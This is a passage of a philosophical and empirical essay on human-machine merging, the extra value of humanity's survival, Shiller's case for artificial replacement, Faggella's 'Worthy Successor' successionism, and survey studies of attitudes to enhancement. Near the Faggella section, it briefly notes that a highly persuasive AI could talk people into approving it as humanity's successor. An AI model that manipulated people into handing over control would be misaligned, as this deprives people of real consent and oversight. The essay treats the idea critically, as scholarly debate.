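The test would also exclude fewer hybrids than Hoel's tone suggests. He accepts people who live for centuries, and even immortal ones, since many characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal. A hybrid with a better memory and a quicker grasp of Shakespeare's English might enjoy the plays more than most living people do. Hoel seems to care whether people still love, envy and bury one another, and an implant need not change that.

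One of Hoel's readers objects in the comments that humanness is the problem. Humans are wiping out other species, the reader writes, partly because a minor inconvenience today feels more real to them than a catastrophe tomorrow, so it might be best to edit that trait out. Hoel admits that a human future could include religious wars and another holocaust, and still prefers it. But a person can want love and poetry to continue without wanting short-sightedness to continue. Hoel needs a reason to preserve all human traits, and the best available is probably caution, because nobody knows which traits depend on which others.

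### Whether the extra value has a definite size

Fanciullo objects to the view, held by Frick and Scheffler among others, that humanity has value beyond the welfare of future lives. He first considers a future in which all lives would be miserable for ever. Extinction would then be better, and he expects his opponents to agree, since Frick says that humanity should survive in a flourishing state, not one in which it "grimly soldiers on". Fanciullo expects them also to prefer extinction if every future life would be just barely not worth living, but to prefer survival if every life would be just barely worth living. He then changes the lives one at a time from barely good to barely bad. At some point, survival stops being better than extinction. On the welfare aggregation view, this happens when the bad lives balance the good ones. If humanity has extra value, it presumably happens later,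 and Fanciullo asks at what point.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose there will be 1,000 future people. Of these, b have lives worth −1 and the rest have lives worth +1, and humanity's survival adds an extra value V. The total value of survival is

V + (1,000 − b) − b = V + 1,000 − 2b.

Extinction is worth 0, so survival is better if b is less than 500 + V/2. If V is 100, survival is better with up to 549 bad lives, and if V is 600, with up to 799. Anyone who thinks extinction would be better if all 1,000 lives were bad must set V below 1,000, but Frick's and Scheffler's arguments don't narrow V down further.

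One way out is to say that humanity has its extra value only when total welfare is not negative. Fanciullo replies that the extra value would then affect whether survival is better than extinction only when good and bad lives balanced exactly, so it would be tiny. But a value that seldom affects which outcome is better need not be tiny, because it can still greatly change how much people should do to bring that outcome about. Suppose that future lives would have a total welfare of 10, the extra value, V, is 100, and people alive now can prevent extinction only by making sacrifices. Without the extra value, they should give up at most 10 units of their own welfare, but with it they should give up as many as 110.

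The proposal has a different fault, which is that a small change in one person's life can make an implausibly large difference to the value of survival. With 500 good and 500 bad lives, survival would be worth 100. If one more life went from barely good to barely bad, total welfare would fall to −2 and humanity would lose its entire extra value, so survival would be worth −2. The extra value could instead fade gradually as lives got worse, but then someone would have to say how quickly, which would raise Fanciullo's question again.

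Fanciullo also considers whether survival and extinction might be "imprecisely equal". Neither Einstein nor Bach seems to have been the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal either, because one more paper would not have put Einstein ahead. A future with slightly more bad lives than good ones might compare with extinction in the same way. Fanciullo answers that some future in the series must still be the first that is definitely worse than extinction, and that any choice of which one would be arbitrary.

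That is true, but the same problem affects most comparisons between different goods. No principle determines how many hospital beds a cathedral is worth, yet few people conclude that cathedrals are worth nothing. The welfare aggregation view avoids the problem here only because Fanciullo stipulates how good each life is. To judge whether a real woman's life was barely worth living, someone would have to weigh her friendships against her chronic pain, and no principle determines how to do that either.

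Fanciullo concedes that he has not disproved the extra value, and that its size may be a fact nobody knows. His argument gives some reason to prefer the simpler theory, but probably not enough to persuade someone who is already confident that humanity matters for its own sake. The argument matters more for policy. Finneron-Burns points out that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual people. A government that banned implants to preserve human-like life would impose definite losses on patients and other citizens for the sake of a value whose size it could not even roughly estimate.

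### What would have to continue

All of these arguments depend on what humanity is. Finneron-Burns starts with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings together. By this definition, humanity ends when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. She tests the definition against three imagined cases.

- In "Last Man Standing", a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can't rebuild the population.
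- In "The Stupid Virus", a disease takes away everyone's ability to reason, so nobody can make art, do science or use complex language.
- In "Hell on Earth", everyone lives a wretched life, for example under a totalitarian world government.

The species survives in each case, but Finneron-Burns thinks humanity arguably does not. Someone who had worked to prevent extinction would hardly be satisfied if a few happy people survived. This suggests that people who want humanity to continue want reason, culture and flourishing to continue, not just the species.

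Some philosophers conclude that the species doesn't matter. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, extends the word to any new kind of moral agent that humans create. Humanity could then survive the death of the last human if uploads or conscious AI systems continued science, art and friendship.

Finneron-Burns resists this conclusion. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and holds that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans simply to die out. She acknowledges that she must then explain why bodies matter. Drawing on Williams, she argues that it may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots write symphonies, but it matters to us that our own kind writes them.

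Her treatment of "Hell on Earth" has the odd consequence that a revolution that freed the survivors would bring humanity back from extinction, because she counts humanity as already extinct when everyone is wretched. It seems more natural to say that humanity had survived but had lost, perhaps temporarily, much of what made its survival worth wanting. That would also keep what humanity is separate from why it is valuable. Her proposal matters most for machines, where it rests entirely on a feeling of kinship that some people have and others don't.

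Frick describes a further case, in which each human generation starts from scratch and never learns that earlier ones existed. The species survives with all its capacities, but Frick thinks that much of what "humanity" means would be lost. These generations lack a shared history, in which people remember what earlier generations did and build on it. Someone might therefore care about the continuation of at least three things: the species, its capacities and its history. The capacities could also continue without the species, for example if aliens in a distant galaxy compose music and do science, but few people would find that much comfort if humanity died out.

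The table applies these three criteria to four possible futures. For the species it uses the test of interbreeding that Agar relies on.

| Future | Same species? | Same capacities? | Shared history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with implants | Yes | Yes, unless the implants suppress something important | Yes |
| People whose neurons have all been replaced | Yes, though their brains are no longer human tissue | Only if they still have experiences | Yes, since they keep their memories and families |
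| Uploads | No | Only if a simulated brain has experiences | Yes, through copied memories, though it is disputed whether an upload is the person it copies |
| AI built from scratch | No | Depends on the design and on whether it has experiences | In part, if it learned from human records and continues human traditions |

The entries for capacities assume that a being must feel something to appreciate music or love a friend. The entries in the species column depend on how beings reproduce as well as on their brains. A couple whose neurons had all been replaced could still conceive an ordinary baby, so their kind of hybrid would exist only as long as each new generation chose the operation. Uploads would make copies instead of having children. If everyone uploaded and destroyed their original body, the species would end, even though everyone alive would remember belonging to it.

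AI built from scratch is the hardest case for the history column. Lavazza (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, considers whether humanoid robots that learned to imitate people's salient characteristics could preserve humanity's value and hand it down if humans died out. Lavazza acknowledges that someone would have to select which characteristics to copy, and suggests leaving this to an algorithm. Families don't pick their traditions from a list. Heirs who received only selected parts of human history would have a weaker connection to it than an upload who remembered her grandmother, though still a far better claim to it than the distant aliens.

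### Which arguments hybrids would satisfy

Williams's loyalty to the species and Finneron-Burns's definition give the most support to biological humans. But they would not exclude every hybrid, because they rely on a feeling of kinship that can extend to new members. Nobody treats people with deep brain stimulators as a different kind of being. If surgeons replaced a man's neurons over thirty years, his wife and children would probably still think of him as one of them, as long as he still seemed to love them. People would find it harder to feel kinship with an AI system that nobody had ever known as a human.

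For Cohen, much would depend on whether merging replaced humanity or only altered it. Merging gradually would be more like renewing a church's stones over several centuries, which leaves the town with the same church, than like knocking it down. But a slow change could still replace humanity, just as masons who altered the design a little in each generation could eventually leave the town without a church. Someone with Cohen's attitude could therefore welcome hybrids who kept what is valuable in human life, but would regret a merger that gradually removed it.

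None of the capacities on Frick's list requires a brain made of cells, so hybrids could have them all, and so could uploads if they have experiences. His reasons might also extend to an AI that understood itself as part of human history. Frick's comparison with works of art is less favourable to successors, because an art lover who wants a particular painting to last won't accept an equally good painting by someone else as a substitute.

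Scheffler's argument depends on what the successors would care about. A historian who spends her life on medieval Wales needs later readers who are curious about it, and it makes little difference to her whether they think with neurons or silicon. Successors with fully human bodies but no interest in anything people now do would give her work hardly more point than an empty planet would. Many kinds of hybrid would give it a point, as long as their values did not drift too far from those of people now. Kaczmarek and Beard's argument about past sacrifices is also compatible with hybrids, since a woman who went hungry so that her descendants could live well might think it worthwhile even if some of them became uploads.

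On the welfare aggregation view, the better future is whichever one contains more welfare, whether humans or hybrids live in it. The philosopher Derek Shiller further concludes that people should make way for AIs that would have much better lives.

A mixed future would avoid some of these conflicts. If most people merged but several hundred million did not, the species would continue rather than be replaced. Whether that satisfied Finneron-Burns would depend on how the unmerged people lived. Her example of the last man and woman suggests that they would need to be numerous and independent enough to sustain their own culture, and that it wouldn't be enough for a few to live comfortably on a reserve while others made all the discoveries and music.

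## Whether people should make way for beings with better lives

Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that once people can build artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives, they should let humanity die out and leave the Earth's resources to those beings. Most advocates of merging don't want this, because they expect people to be part of whatever comes next. But some of them share Shiller's premises, so his argument is also relevant to whether merging could stop before it replaces humanity.

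### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, happiness, friendship and creativity. He also assumes that leaving out human vices will be comparatively easy. Evolution shaped people to survive, not to live well, so they age, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly, but a designer would not need to copy these traits.

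He then adds the Future Beneficence Principle, under which people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so while giving up comparatively little, even if this changes who those generations are. He supports it with a more widely accepted principle about harm, which is that people should not make themselves better off when this would reduce the well-being of future generations by far more. For example, it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for economic gain, even though the people who suffered most would not have existed without that choice.

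Shiller sees no good way to accept a duty not to harm while rejecting a duty to benefit. The two are easy to tell apart in ordinary life, where a thief who takes a man's wallet makes him worse off and a passer-by who gives him nothing does not. But if each choice would bring different people into existence, neither choice makes anyone better or worse off, and we can only choose between a better-off population and a worse-off one. A rule against choosing the worse-off population then looks much like a rule in favour of choosing the better-off one. Shiller adds that nearly every policy with distant effects benefits some future people and harms others, so counting only the harms would rule out many policies that were good on the whole.

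The last step is that the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support artificial beings who would get more out of them. Shiller concludes that when such beings become possible, people should engineer their own extinction to free those resources. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that all animal life on Earth should become extinct too, which would end the suffering of wild animals.

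He does not want humanity to die out through force or suicide. It could disappear through generational replacement, or because each generation was much smaller than the last. The last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He claims only that dying out would be "the good and decent thing" to do. He leaves open whether it would be a duty, and he does not want to stop anyone from having children.

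These limits make the thesis milder than it sounds, but also much harder to put into practice. Suppose 99% of couples stopped having children, while the other 1% had four each and their descendants did the same. The population would fall steeply, then double every generation and return to its old size after about 200 years.

### His replies to three objections

One objection to making way for beings with better lives is that imperfection makes life worth living, because an achievement means little if nobody could have failed. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections were good for them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the right amount of misery. People also don't usually set others up to fail so that they will value success more, for example by teaching children to mismanage money.

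Another objection is that people could improve themselves instead. Shiller expects this to be harder than creating new beings from scratch, since human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair. And even perfected humans would need food and space, so the same resources would support fewer of them than of the new beings.

The last objection Shiller considers is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that humans have destroyed a great deal of natural diversity. He also doubts that it would be fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. If the species were worth preserving anyway, he adds, a token number of people in small communities would be enough.

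The reply about imperfection seems right, given his assumption that designers can build any mind they like. The reply about diversity is less convincing because it treats humans as specimens to preserve. People who want humanity to continue usually want it to go on making its own history, and a few small communities that exist only because others tolerate them could hardly do that.

### Where the premises can be resisted

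Shiller accepts that a sceptic could start from the claim that human extinction is unacceptable and conclude that one of the argument's premises must be false. He thinks it very reasonable to doubt that anyone could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. But he warns that this doubt does not answer the moral question, and that a person who relied on it would have no objection left if the science of consciousness improved.

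Shiller's assumption about vices is more open to doubt than he allows. Designers might be able to build loyal, caring and good-humoured beings, but judging by the models of competition, such beings could lose out to others that put everything into expansion. Even if designers could leave out vices, their successors would still need some arrangement that protected them from this competition, and the designers would have to stay free of competitive pressure while they set it up.

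Someone can also hold that people must not give anyone a bad start without holding that they must fill the world with the best possible lives. If people heat the planet, somebody will live through the droughts and may have a complaint, even if she would not otherwise have existed, just as Ana might complain about her implant. But if people decline to build the artificial beings, those beings will never exist to complain, and the humans who live instead will have good lives. On this view, however, there is nothing wrong with choosing modestly happy descendants over far happier ones who would need no more resources, and that choice seems at least odd.

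People can also deny that they would be giving up little by making way. Many want grandchildren, and if Scheffler is right, many more depend on the thought that others will carry on what they care about. Finally, they can deny that successors could replace humanity's value. Shiller thinks artificial beings would obviously lack only naturalness, and that it would be ad hoc to make this the chief virtue. But Cohen wanted to keep the medieval church because it was valuable and already existed, and that reason doesn't depend on naturalness.

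### Ten humans or twenty artificial beings

Suppose the same resources could support either ten humans with a welfare of 50 each or twenty artificial beings with a welfare of 90 each if they are conscious and 0 if they are not. The humans' total welfare is 500. If p is the probability that the artificial beings are conscious, their expected total is 1,800p, which is greater than 500 when p is above 5/18, or about 0.28. If only expected total welfare matters, people should make way for the artificial beings even when p is 0.3, which means the beings are probably not conscious.

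The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Artificial beings come out ahead if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| The resources support only ten artificial beings | 0.56 |
| If the beings are conscious, there is a one in four chance that their lives are worth −90 instead of 90 | 0.56 |
| The survival of humanity has an extra value of 400 | 0.50 |
| The resources support 1,000 artificial beings | 0.006 |

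If only expected welfare counts, the number of beings matters most. If artificial minds were cheap enough to make in large numbers, even a less than 1% chance that they felt anything would justify replacing humans with them. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that expected welfare is the only thing to consider, whatever they think of artificial minds.

The sum also ignores the fact that extinction is permanent. Suppose the choice affects the next ten centuries, each worth 500 if humans live in it and 1,800 if conscious artificial beings do, and p is 0.4. Replacing humans at once has an expected value of 0.4 × 18,000 = 7,200, compared with 5,000 for never replacing them. Now suppose that researchers would find out within a century whether the artificial beings were conscious. People could wait, and make way only if the answer was yes:

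500 + (0.4 × 16,200) + (0.6 × 4,500) = 9,680.

Waiting is much better than either alternative. Immediate replacement beats it only if p is above about 0.79. If researchers could never find out, waiting would gain nothing and the threshold would go back to 0.28.

Splitting the resources would also limit the damage from a mistake. When p is 0.4, five humans and ten artificial beings have an expected total of 610, less than the 720 for artificial beings alone, but their total can't fall below 250. Someone choosing for everyone who would ever live might sensibly accept the lower expected total.

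The sum leaves out who already has a claim to the resources. If the ten humans are alive, they have homes, plans and promises from one another. A farmer does not owe his land to beings who might enjoy it more, and he owes it even less to beings who will exist only if he gives it up. Shiller respects such claims by ruling out force, but the arithmetic alone would not rule it out.

### A duty to posthumans

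In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Jon Rueda considers a similar duty in the case of descendants whom people would change genetically so much that the two groups could no longer interbreed. The Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity holds that people have a duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than their own. Rueda argues that, for someone who cares impartially about total well-being, this principle could make self-extinction a duty and not just a generous act.

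Rueda then rejects the principle for three reasons. Many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, perhaps violently. Present generations and laboratory animals would bear the burdens of pursuing a benefit that might never arrive, for example if an asteroid struck halfway through. And posthumans might not value what people had designed them to enjoy. They might even be dissatisfied with their own well-being and seek extinction to make room for an even better species.

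The points about conflict and sacrifice are good reasons not to start such a programme now. They are weaker objections to Shiller, whose principle applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small, so he could accept both and wait. Endless replacement is a harder problem for him. Under his principle, the twenty artificial beings should make way for others who could live twice as well, or for forty who could live equally well on the same energy. Shiller hopes for lives that are already optimal, but there is no obvious limit to how efficiently a mind could run. Each generation would then exist mainly to prepare for the next, and it is unclear when anyone would get to enjoy the utopia.

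### Successors who carry on human projects

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues for creating successors because they would benefit people alive now. He accepts Scheffler's view that people's lives have more meaning if others will live after them. He thinks those others need not be human, as long as they share people's ways of thinking and much of what people care about. To support this, he adapts Scheffler's asteroid case so that the asteroid destroys a next generation made up entirely of human-like androids. He expects this to dismay readers about as much as the destruction of human descendants would.

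Danaher thinks artificial offspring could be better heirs than biological children. They would not need air or water and could survive long journeys through space, so human projects might outlast the Sun. They could be less prone to distraction and weakness of will. Creating them would not impose the burdens of pregnancy on women. He sees these as reasons to create artificial offspring as well as biological children, but he does not say that anyone is obliged to do so.

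Shiller and Danaher want different things from humanity's successors. Danaher stresses that his artificial offspring must have abilities within or slightly beyond the normal human range, since beings too unlike people might drop human projects. Shiller wants successors to have the best lives possible, and those lives might not include any interest in human projects such as the study of medieval Wales. Someone persuaded by Danaher therefore has a reason to object to the successors that Shiller would find ideal.

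Danaher thinks behaviour is enough to judge whether a being is conscious. Nobody can prove that another human is conscious, he says, so if artificial offspring act as if they feel, people should worry no more about whether they do than about whether future children will. This argument is too quick, because parents know that a child has the same kind of brain as they do, made in the same way, and they have no such evidence about an android that engineers built to resemble a person.

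Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose their imitative robots only as a fallback, in case a slow disaster such as climate change or an incurable virus made human extinction unavoidable. They take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a robot studies a sick girl so it can take her place if she dies. Each robot would store the memories of the person it copied as stories, images and sounds.

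Lavazza and Vilaça admit that such robots probably would not be conscious as people are, and that they would preserve only part of what is valuable. But they still see some worth in the robots, which might behave morally, for instance by accepting damage to help one another, and might restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings who could feel again. The chance of bringing back beings who can feel is the better reason to build the robots. It is hard to see how unfeeling robots being considerate to one another would be good for anyone, but a planet where conscious life might return is clearly better than one where it could not.

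The fallback avoids the worst difficulty in Shiller's proposal. If humans are certain to die out anyway, the artificial beings would not take the place of future humans, so any chance that they would have good lives is a reason to create them, provided that they are unlikely to suffer. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that people could vote to let their proposed algorithm choose the robots' traits, after training it to favour traits such as non-violence. But they also wonder whether a society of kind, submissive robots like Klara would flourish, and whoever set the algorithm's training goals would already have largely answered that question.

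### What kind of loss extinction would be

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. People who hold an equivalence view, as Torres does with some qualifications, think nothing else about extinction is bad, while those who hold a further-loss view think the absence of later generations is bad too. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity not to exist than to continue, usually because of human suffering or the damage people do to nature, though most of them oppose killing anyone.

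Torres applies the scheme to an AI system that kills everyone and to one that persuades everyone not to have children. The table adds Shiller's case, in which people stop having children and conscious beings with better lives take over. It also divides further-loss views by what the loss is supposed to be.

| View | Everyone freely stops having children, with no successors | The same, with happier conscious successors |
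|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Not bad |
| Further loss, of future welfare | Very bad | Better than survival |
| Further loss, of humanity itself | Bad | Still bad |
| Pro-extinctionist, because life contains suffering | Better than survival | Depends on whether the successors suffer |
| Pro-extinctionist, for the sake of nature | Better than survival | Depends on what the successors do to nature |

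The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres quotes, said that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But the theory of value behind that remark implies that such a refusal could become admirable if happier beings were ready to take humans' place. Shiller is therefore an unusual pro-extinctionist, who wants humans to disappear because he thinks good lives matter so much, not because he thinks life is bad.

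Torres points out that broad definitions of humanity, such as Bostrom's, can hide this disagreement. Two people can both say they want to prevent human extinction, even though one would welcome the end of *Homo sapiens* and the other would be appalled by it.

### Successionism in San Francisco

Some people in the AI industry now discuss handing over the future to AI as a practical aim. In 2025 the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor". About 100 AI researchers, philosophers and technologists came, according to a press report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella holds that the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future course of life. He wrote in his invitation to the reporter that the event was about "posthuman transition",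 not an AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

Shiller's argument doesn't support this aim as stated. Shiller cares about how good the successors' lives would be, while Faggella's formula mentions power and wisdom, which a machine might have without feeling anything. Wisdom also doesn't guarantee good values. In Hughes and Bostrom's exchange of letters with Agar, Bostrom grants that posthumans may be mistaken about values, just as people today may be.

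A candidate could also easily pass a test that relies on people's glad consent without being worthy. AI systems are already more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations, so a more capable one might talk people into approving of it. The test would be safer if people specified beforehand what would count as worthy and someone other than the candidate judged whether it met that standard.

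Handing over control and dying out are also separate outcomes. People could live comfortably for millennia under a machine that made all the important decisions, and they could go extinct while still in charge. Shiller argues for extinction on the grounds that humans use up resources, which is no reason to give up control before then. Faggella seems to argue for giving up control because something wiser would choose better, but that doesn't give humans a reason to stop having children. Attendance at one party is also poor evidence of how many people in the industry hold either view, since guests may come out of curiosity.

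### Merging as a middle course

Altman and Phoenix both present merging as a way to avoid being replaced. By Shiller's reasoning, merging would only be a step towards replacement. Suppose the same resources could also support twelve hybrids with a welfare of 70 each, a total of 840. They would do better than the ten humans, and while they kept living brains there would be little doubt that they were conscious. Artificial beings would then come out ahead only if p was above 840/1,800, or about 0.47, so merging raises the threshold from 0.28 but does not remove it. Hybrids could match the artificial beings' efficiency only by giving up the living tissue that needs food and space, and their consciousness would then be open to the same doubt.

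Danaher similarly says that biological offspring who had overcome human frailty would be equivalent to artificial ones, because they would be products of human skill with a biology very unlike any natural person's. He adds that changing a body is riskier than building a being from scratch, since every new part must work with a system that nobody fully understands.

The difference between merging and replacement matters, though, to anyone who cares about more than total well-being. Under Shiller's proposal, people would give up their future for the benefit of strangers. A woman who merges gets the longer life or better memory herself. She can also keep her marriage and her memories, and she can turn down the next operation. If she has children, they can inherit her stories and quarrels.

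The difference is less clear over many generations. Suppose each generation replaces a tenth of the brain functions that were still biological in their parents. No generation makes a drastic change, but after 22 generations, or roughly 660 years, fewer than a tenth of brain functions are still biological. The result could be the same population that Shiller would have built at the start. Its members would remember their parents, which his artificial beings might not, but they might no longer care about the things their earliest ancestors did.

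The sociologist James Hughes is relaxed about such changes. In an older essay for Gizmodo, he predicted that unmodified people would see the world as divided between those who wanted wider access to enhancement and the corporations and governments that denied it, rather than between humans and posthumans. He compared the struggle to the one for universal healthcare. Wide access would prevent a small enhanced class from pulling away from everyone else, which is a real danger. But it would not stop the gradual loss of biological tissue, and could speed up that loss, because a cheap implant that everybody else has is harder to refuse than an expensive one.

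Merging is a middle course only if people can stop partway. Competition would discourage stopping, since parents who kept more of their children's brains biological might see those children lose jobs to others who had replaced more of theirs. A society that wanted to remain partly human would have to make sure that people with mostly biological brains could still earn a living, and that some parents kept choosing such brains for their children.

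## How the public judges altered humans and a future without humans

People's beliefs about what an altered person has become affect how far they would go in merging with machines and how they would treat anyone who went further. Psychologists have mostly studied these beliefs with invented cases, because hardly anyone has met a person with a brain implant.

### Which changes make someone seem a different person

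Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, who has a car accident and needs a partial brain transplant. In one version of the story, his mind works as before. In the others, he loses either his ability to recognise objects, his memories of his own life, his desires or his moral conscience. Each participant read one version and rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged and 2.7 when he could not recognise objects, which was not a significant difference. It was 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires. When he had lost his conscience, it was 4.8, the only average above the neutral midpoint of 4.

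In a second study, 209 Americans imagined pills that each permanently removed only one trait. On a scale from 0 (the same person as before) to 100 (completely different), removing moral traits averaged 61, other personality traits 52, and desires, memories and perception between 38 and 40. Losing the enjoyment of rock music scored only 29, so most people would probably have thought Mr. B. much the same man after his taste changed from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. Changes for the better could also count as deep, since pills that removed psychopathy and criminality scored 74 and 65.

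Another of the studies is more relevant to hybrids because it included some improved abilities. Seventy-nine Americans imagined meeting a friend they had last seen 40 years earlier, when he was 25, and rated how much each change in him would alter his "true self".

| Change in the friend | Average rating (0 = no impact, 100 = completely alters his true self) |
|---|---|
| He has become cruel | 71 |
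| He has become generous | 61 |
| He is better at planning ahead | 39 |
| He remembers experiences more vividly | 38 |
| He is better at multitasking | 32 |
| He has sharper night vision | 19 |

Judging by these answers, a woman's friends would still see her as the same person if an implant improved her memory and eyesight, but might not if it made her much crueller or much kinder. But the sample was small, and being better at planning ahead is a far smaller change than the ones Altman and Phoenix have in mind.

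The basic finding seems solid. *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated experiments, lists a 2025 replication by Feldman and Wong as successful. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that the effect is weaker or absent in people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits. That would make sense if most people attend to morality because they care about their relationships. In the pill study, losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69 and losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19, although both are the same kind of deficit.

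People might react differently to a real husband or mother. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 relatives and friends of patients through online support groups. About three-quarters were the patient's spouse or partner. The patients had Alzheimer's disease, ALS (which mainly affects movement) or frontotemporal dementia (which often damages empathy and conscience). Respondents reported that the three diseases interfered with daily life about equally. They also rated how far the patient was "still the same person underneath", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average ratings were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia.

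The researchers then used a statistical model to compare symptoms across the diseases. Moral change was by far the strongest predictor of whether a patient seemed to be a different person, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. If two patients differed by one standard deviation in moral change but were otherwise alike, the model would predict a difference of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. Loss of language had a small effect (0.15), while memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral personality traits had no measurable effect.

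The same respondent rated both the patient's morals and identity, which weakens this result. A wife who already feels that her husband is a stranger may judge his honesty more harshly. Still, the result suggests that researchers who ask the families of patients with brain stimulators about extraversion and neuroticism may be missing the changes that would trouble those families most.

People are also reluctant to change these traits in themselves. In four studies, reported in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to enhance various traits. They were much less willing to enhance traits they thought fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. The researchers' ranking, reproduced in Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications*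 (2008), lists reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental traits and empathy and kindness as the most.

People were wariest of a pill for kindness, which is a little odd, since it would do more for others than a pill for reflexes. Their most common worry was about authenticity, which they seem to have kept separate from their view of what should be legal. How morally acceptable they found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it legalised, but not whether they would take it.

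Advertising could remove people's reluctance to enhance traits they consider fundamental to who they are. When Riis and colleagues used a tagline that described a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, participants no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental traits. Patients with OCD have described brain stimulation in much the same way, and a company could use that description to sell an implant to healthy customers.

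### How people regard those with enhancements

Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019), in *Human or Robot?*, found that people tended to dehumanise someone who used a product to raise their mental abilities beyond normal levels, denying the person's capacity for emotion and likening them to a robot. They did not dehumanise someone who used the same product to restore a lost ability, so the presence of a device can't explain the reaction. Dehumanisation also made people less interested in using such products themselves. In a second study, people were less likely to dehumanise the user when they heard that the user wanted to help others, and the results of an online advertising campaign supported selling enhancement this way.

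*Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments that used short stories about people who get brain implants for memory, intelligence or emotional stability. Participants generally approved of implants that relieved an ailment, and even of implants that brought someone up to the best human performance. They were more opposed to implants that gave someone superhuman abilities. The boundary they drew is closer to Agar's boundary between moderate and radical enhancement than to the one between treatment and enhancement, since giving an average man the memory of a champion is already an enhancement.

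People who are easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn implants, as were those whose morality stresses loyalty, authority and purity. People familiar with science fiction were more likely to approve. These are correlations, so science fiction may make people more relaxed about implants, or it may appeal to people who already are.

Hybrids could also impress people. *Served by a cyborg*, by Hess, Mende and colleagues, examined how customers respond to service staff whose technology takes them beyond natural human limits, and considered "superhumanization" alongside dehumanisation. The two could easily occur together. A patient might trust a hybrid surgeon's skill completely but doubt that she cared whether he lived. Hybrids would then get high pay and deference at work but little sympathy when they were hurt.

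Seeing enhanced people as robots would not lower their moral status, but it could distort people's judgements about it. In Gray's sinking-ship case, for example, a reader who finds it natural to put the enhanced passengers last in line for the lifeboats may be responding to their lack of suffering or may find it hard to sympathise with them. Changing the story so that the enhanced passengers suffered as much as anyone else would help to show which explanation is right.

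Attitudes to implants may not carry over to uploads, which keep no living tissue. In the closest of these experiments, Strohminger and Nichols asked 318 Americans to imagine that Jim's soul had left his body and entered a new one with none of his original traits. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the likelihood that his moral traits would come along at 4.7 on average, compared with 4.2 for memories and 2.2 for bodily traits. The ranking was the same whether or not they believed in souls. This result and the finding that Jim mostly remained Jim after a transplant that left his mind unchanged suggest that people might accept an upload with his conscience and memories as Jim. But neither story covers the two main doubts about uploads, that the original Jim might still be alive and that the program might feel nothing.

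### What people would accept for themselves and allow for others

A US survey by the Pew Research Center asked about six possible changes to human abilities without describing how they would be made. Most of the changes drew more excitement than concern, especially those that would improve health, which respondents widely embraced. The answers might have been less favourable if the questions had mentioned methods such as electrodes.

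*The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation technology* describes a vignette study in which people were less willing to use a brain-computer interface to improve their thinking than to improve their movement or senses, and expected fewer others to do so. The suggested explanation is that people see the brain as the seat of identity. That does not fit easily with the low ratings that better planning and memory received in the study of the ageing friend. People may accept that a sharper mind would leave them the same person, but worry that a device that alters thinking might also change other things about them.

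Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, put these questions to a nationally representative sample of 5,556 American adults. Each respondent read about one technology, whose features the researchers varied at random:

- the benefit (cosmetic, health or productivity);
- the method (an implant, gene editing that children would not inherit, or gene editing that they would);
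- the purpose (restoring an ability or enhancing it);
- the side effects (mild and temporary, or severe and long-lasting).

About 53% said they would adopt the technology. Describing the same change as enhancing rather than restoring lowered that share by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did. People were, if anything, slightly more willing to accept gene editing than an implant.

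In the health and productivity scenarios, about 28% said they would refuse an implant no matter how large the benefit. An enhancing purpose raised this share by about nine points, while severe side effects raised it by 3.5. These people wrote far more often than adopters about moral boundaries, human nature and becoming dependent, so making implants safer would probably not persuade most of them.

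People can easily refuse any benefit in a questionnaire, though. In the longevity survey that Bostrom cites, many people who had turned down a very long life later thought it worth a good deal of effort. Refusing a benefit in a questionnaire is also different from refusing an implant that everyone else at work has, which is when Phoenix expects people to give in.

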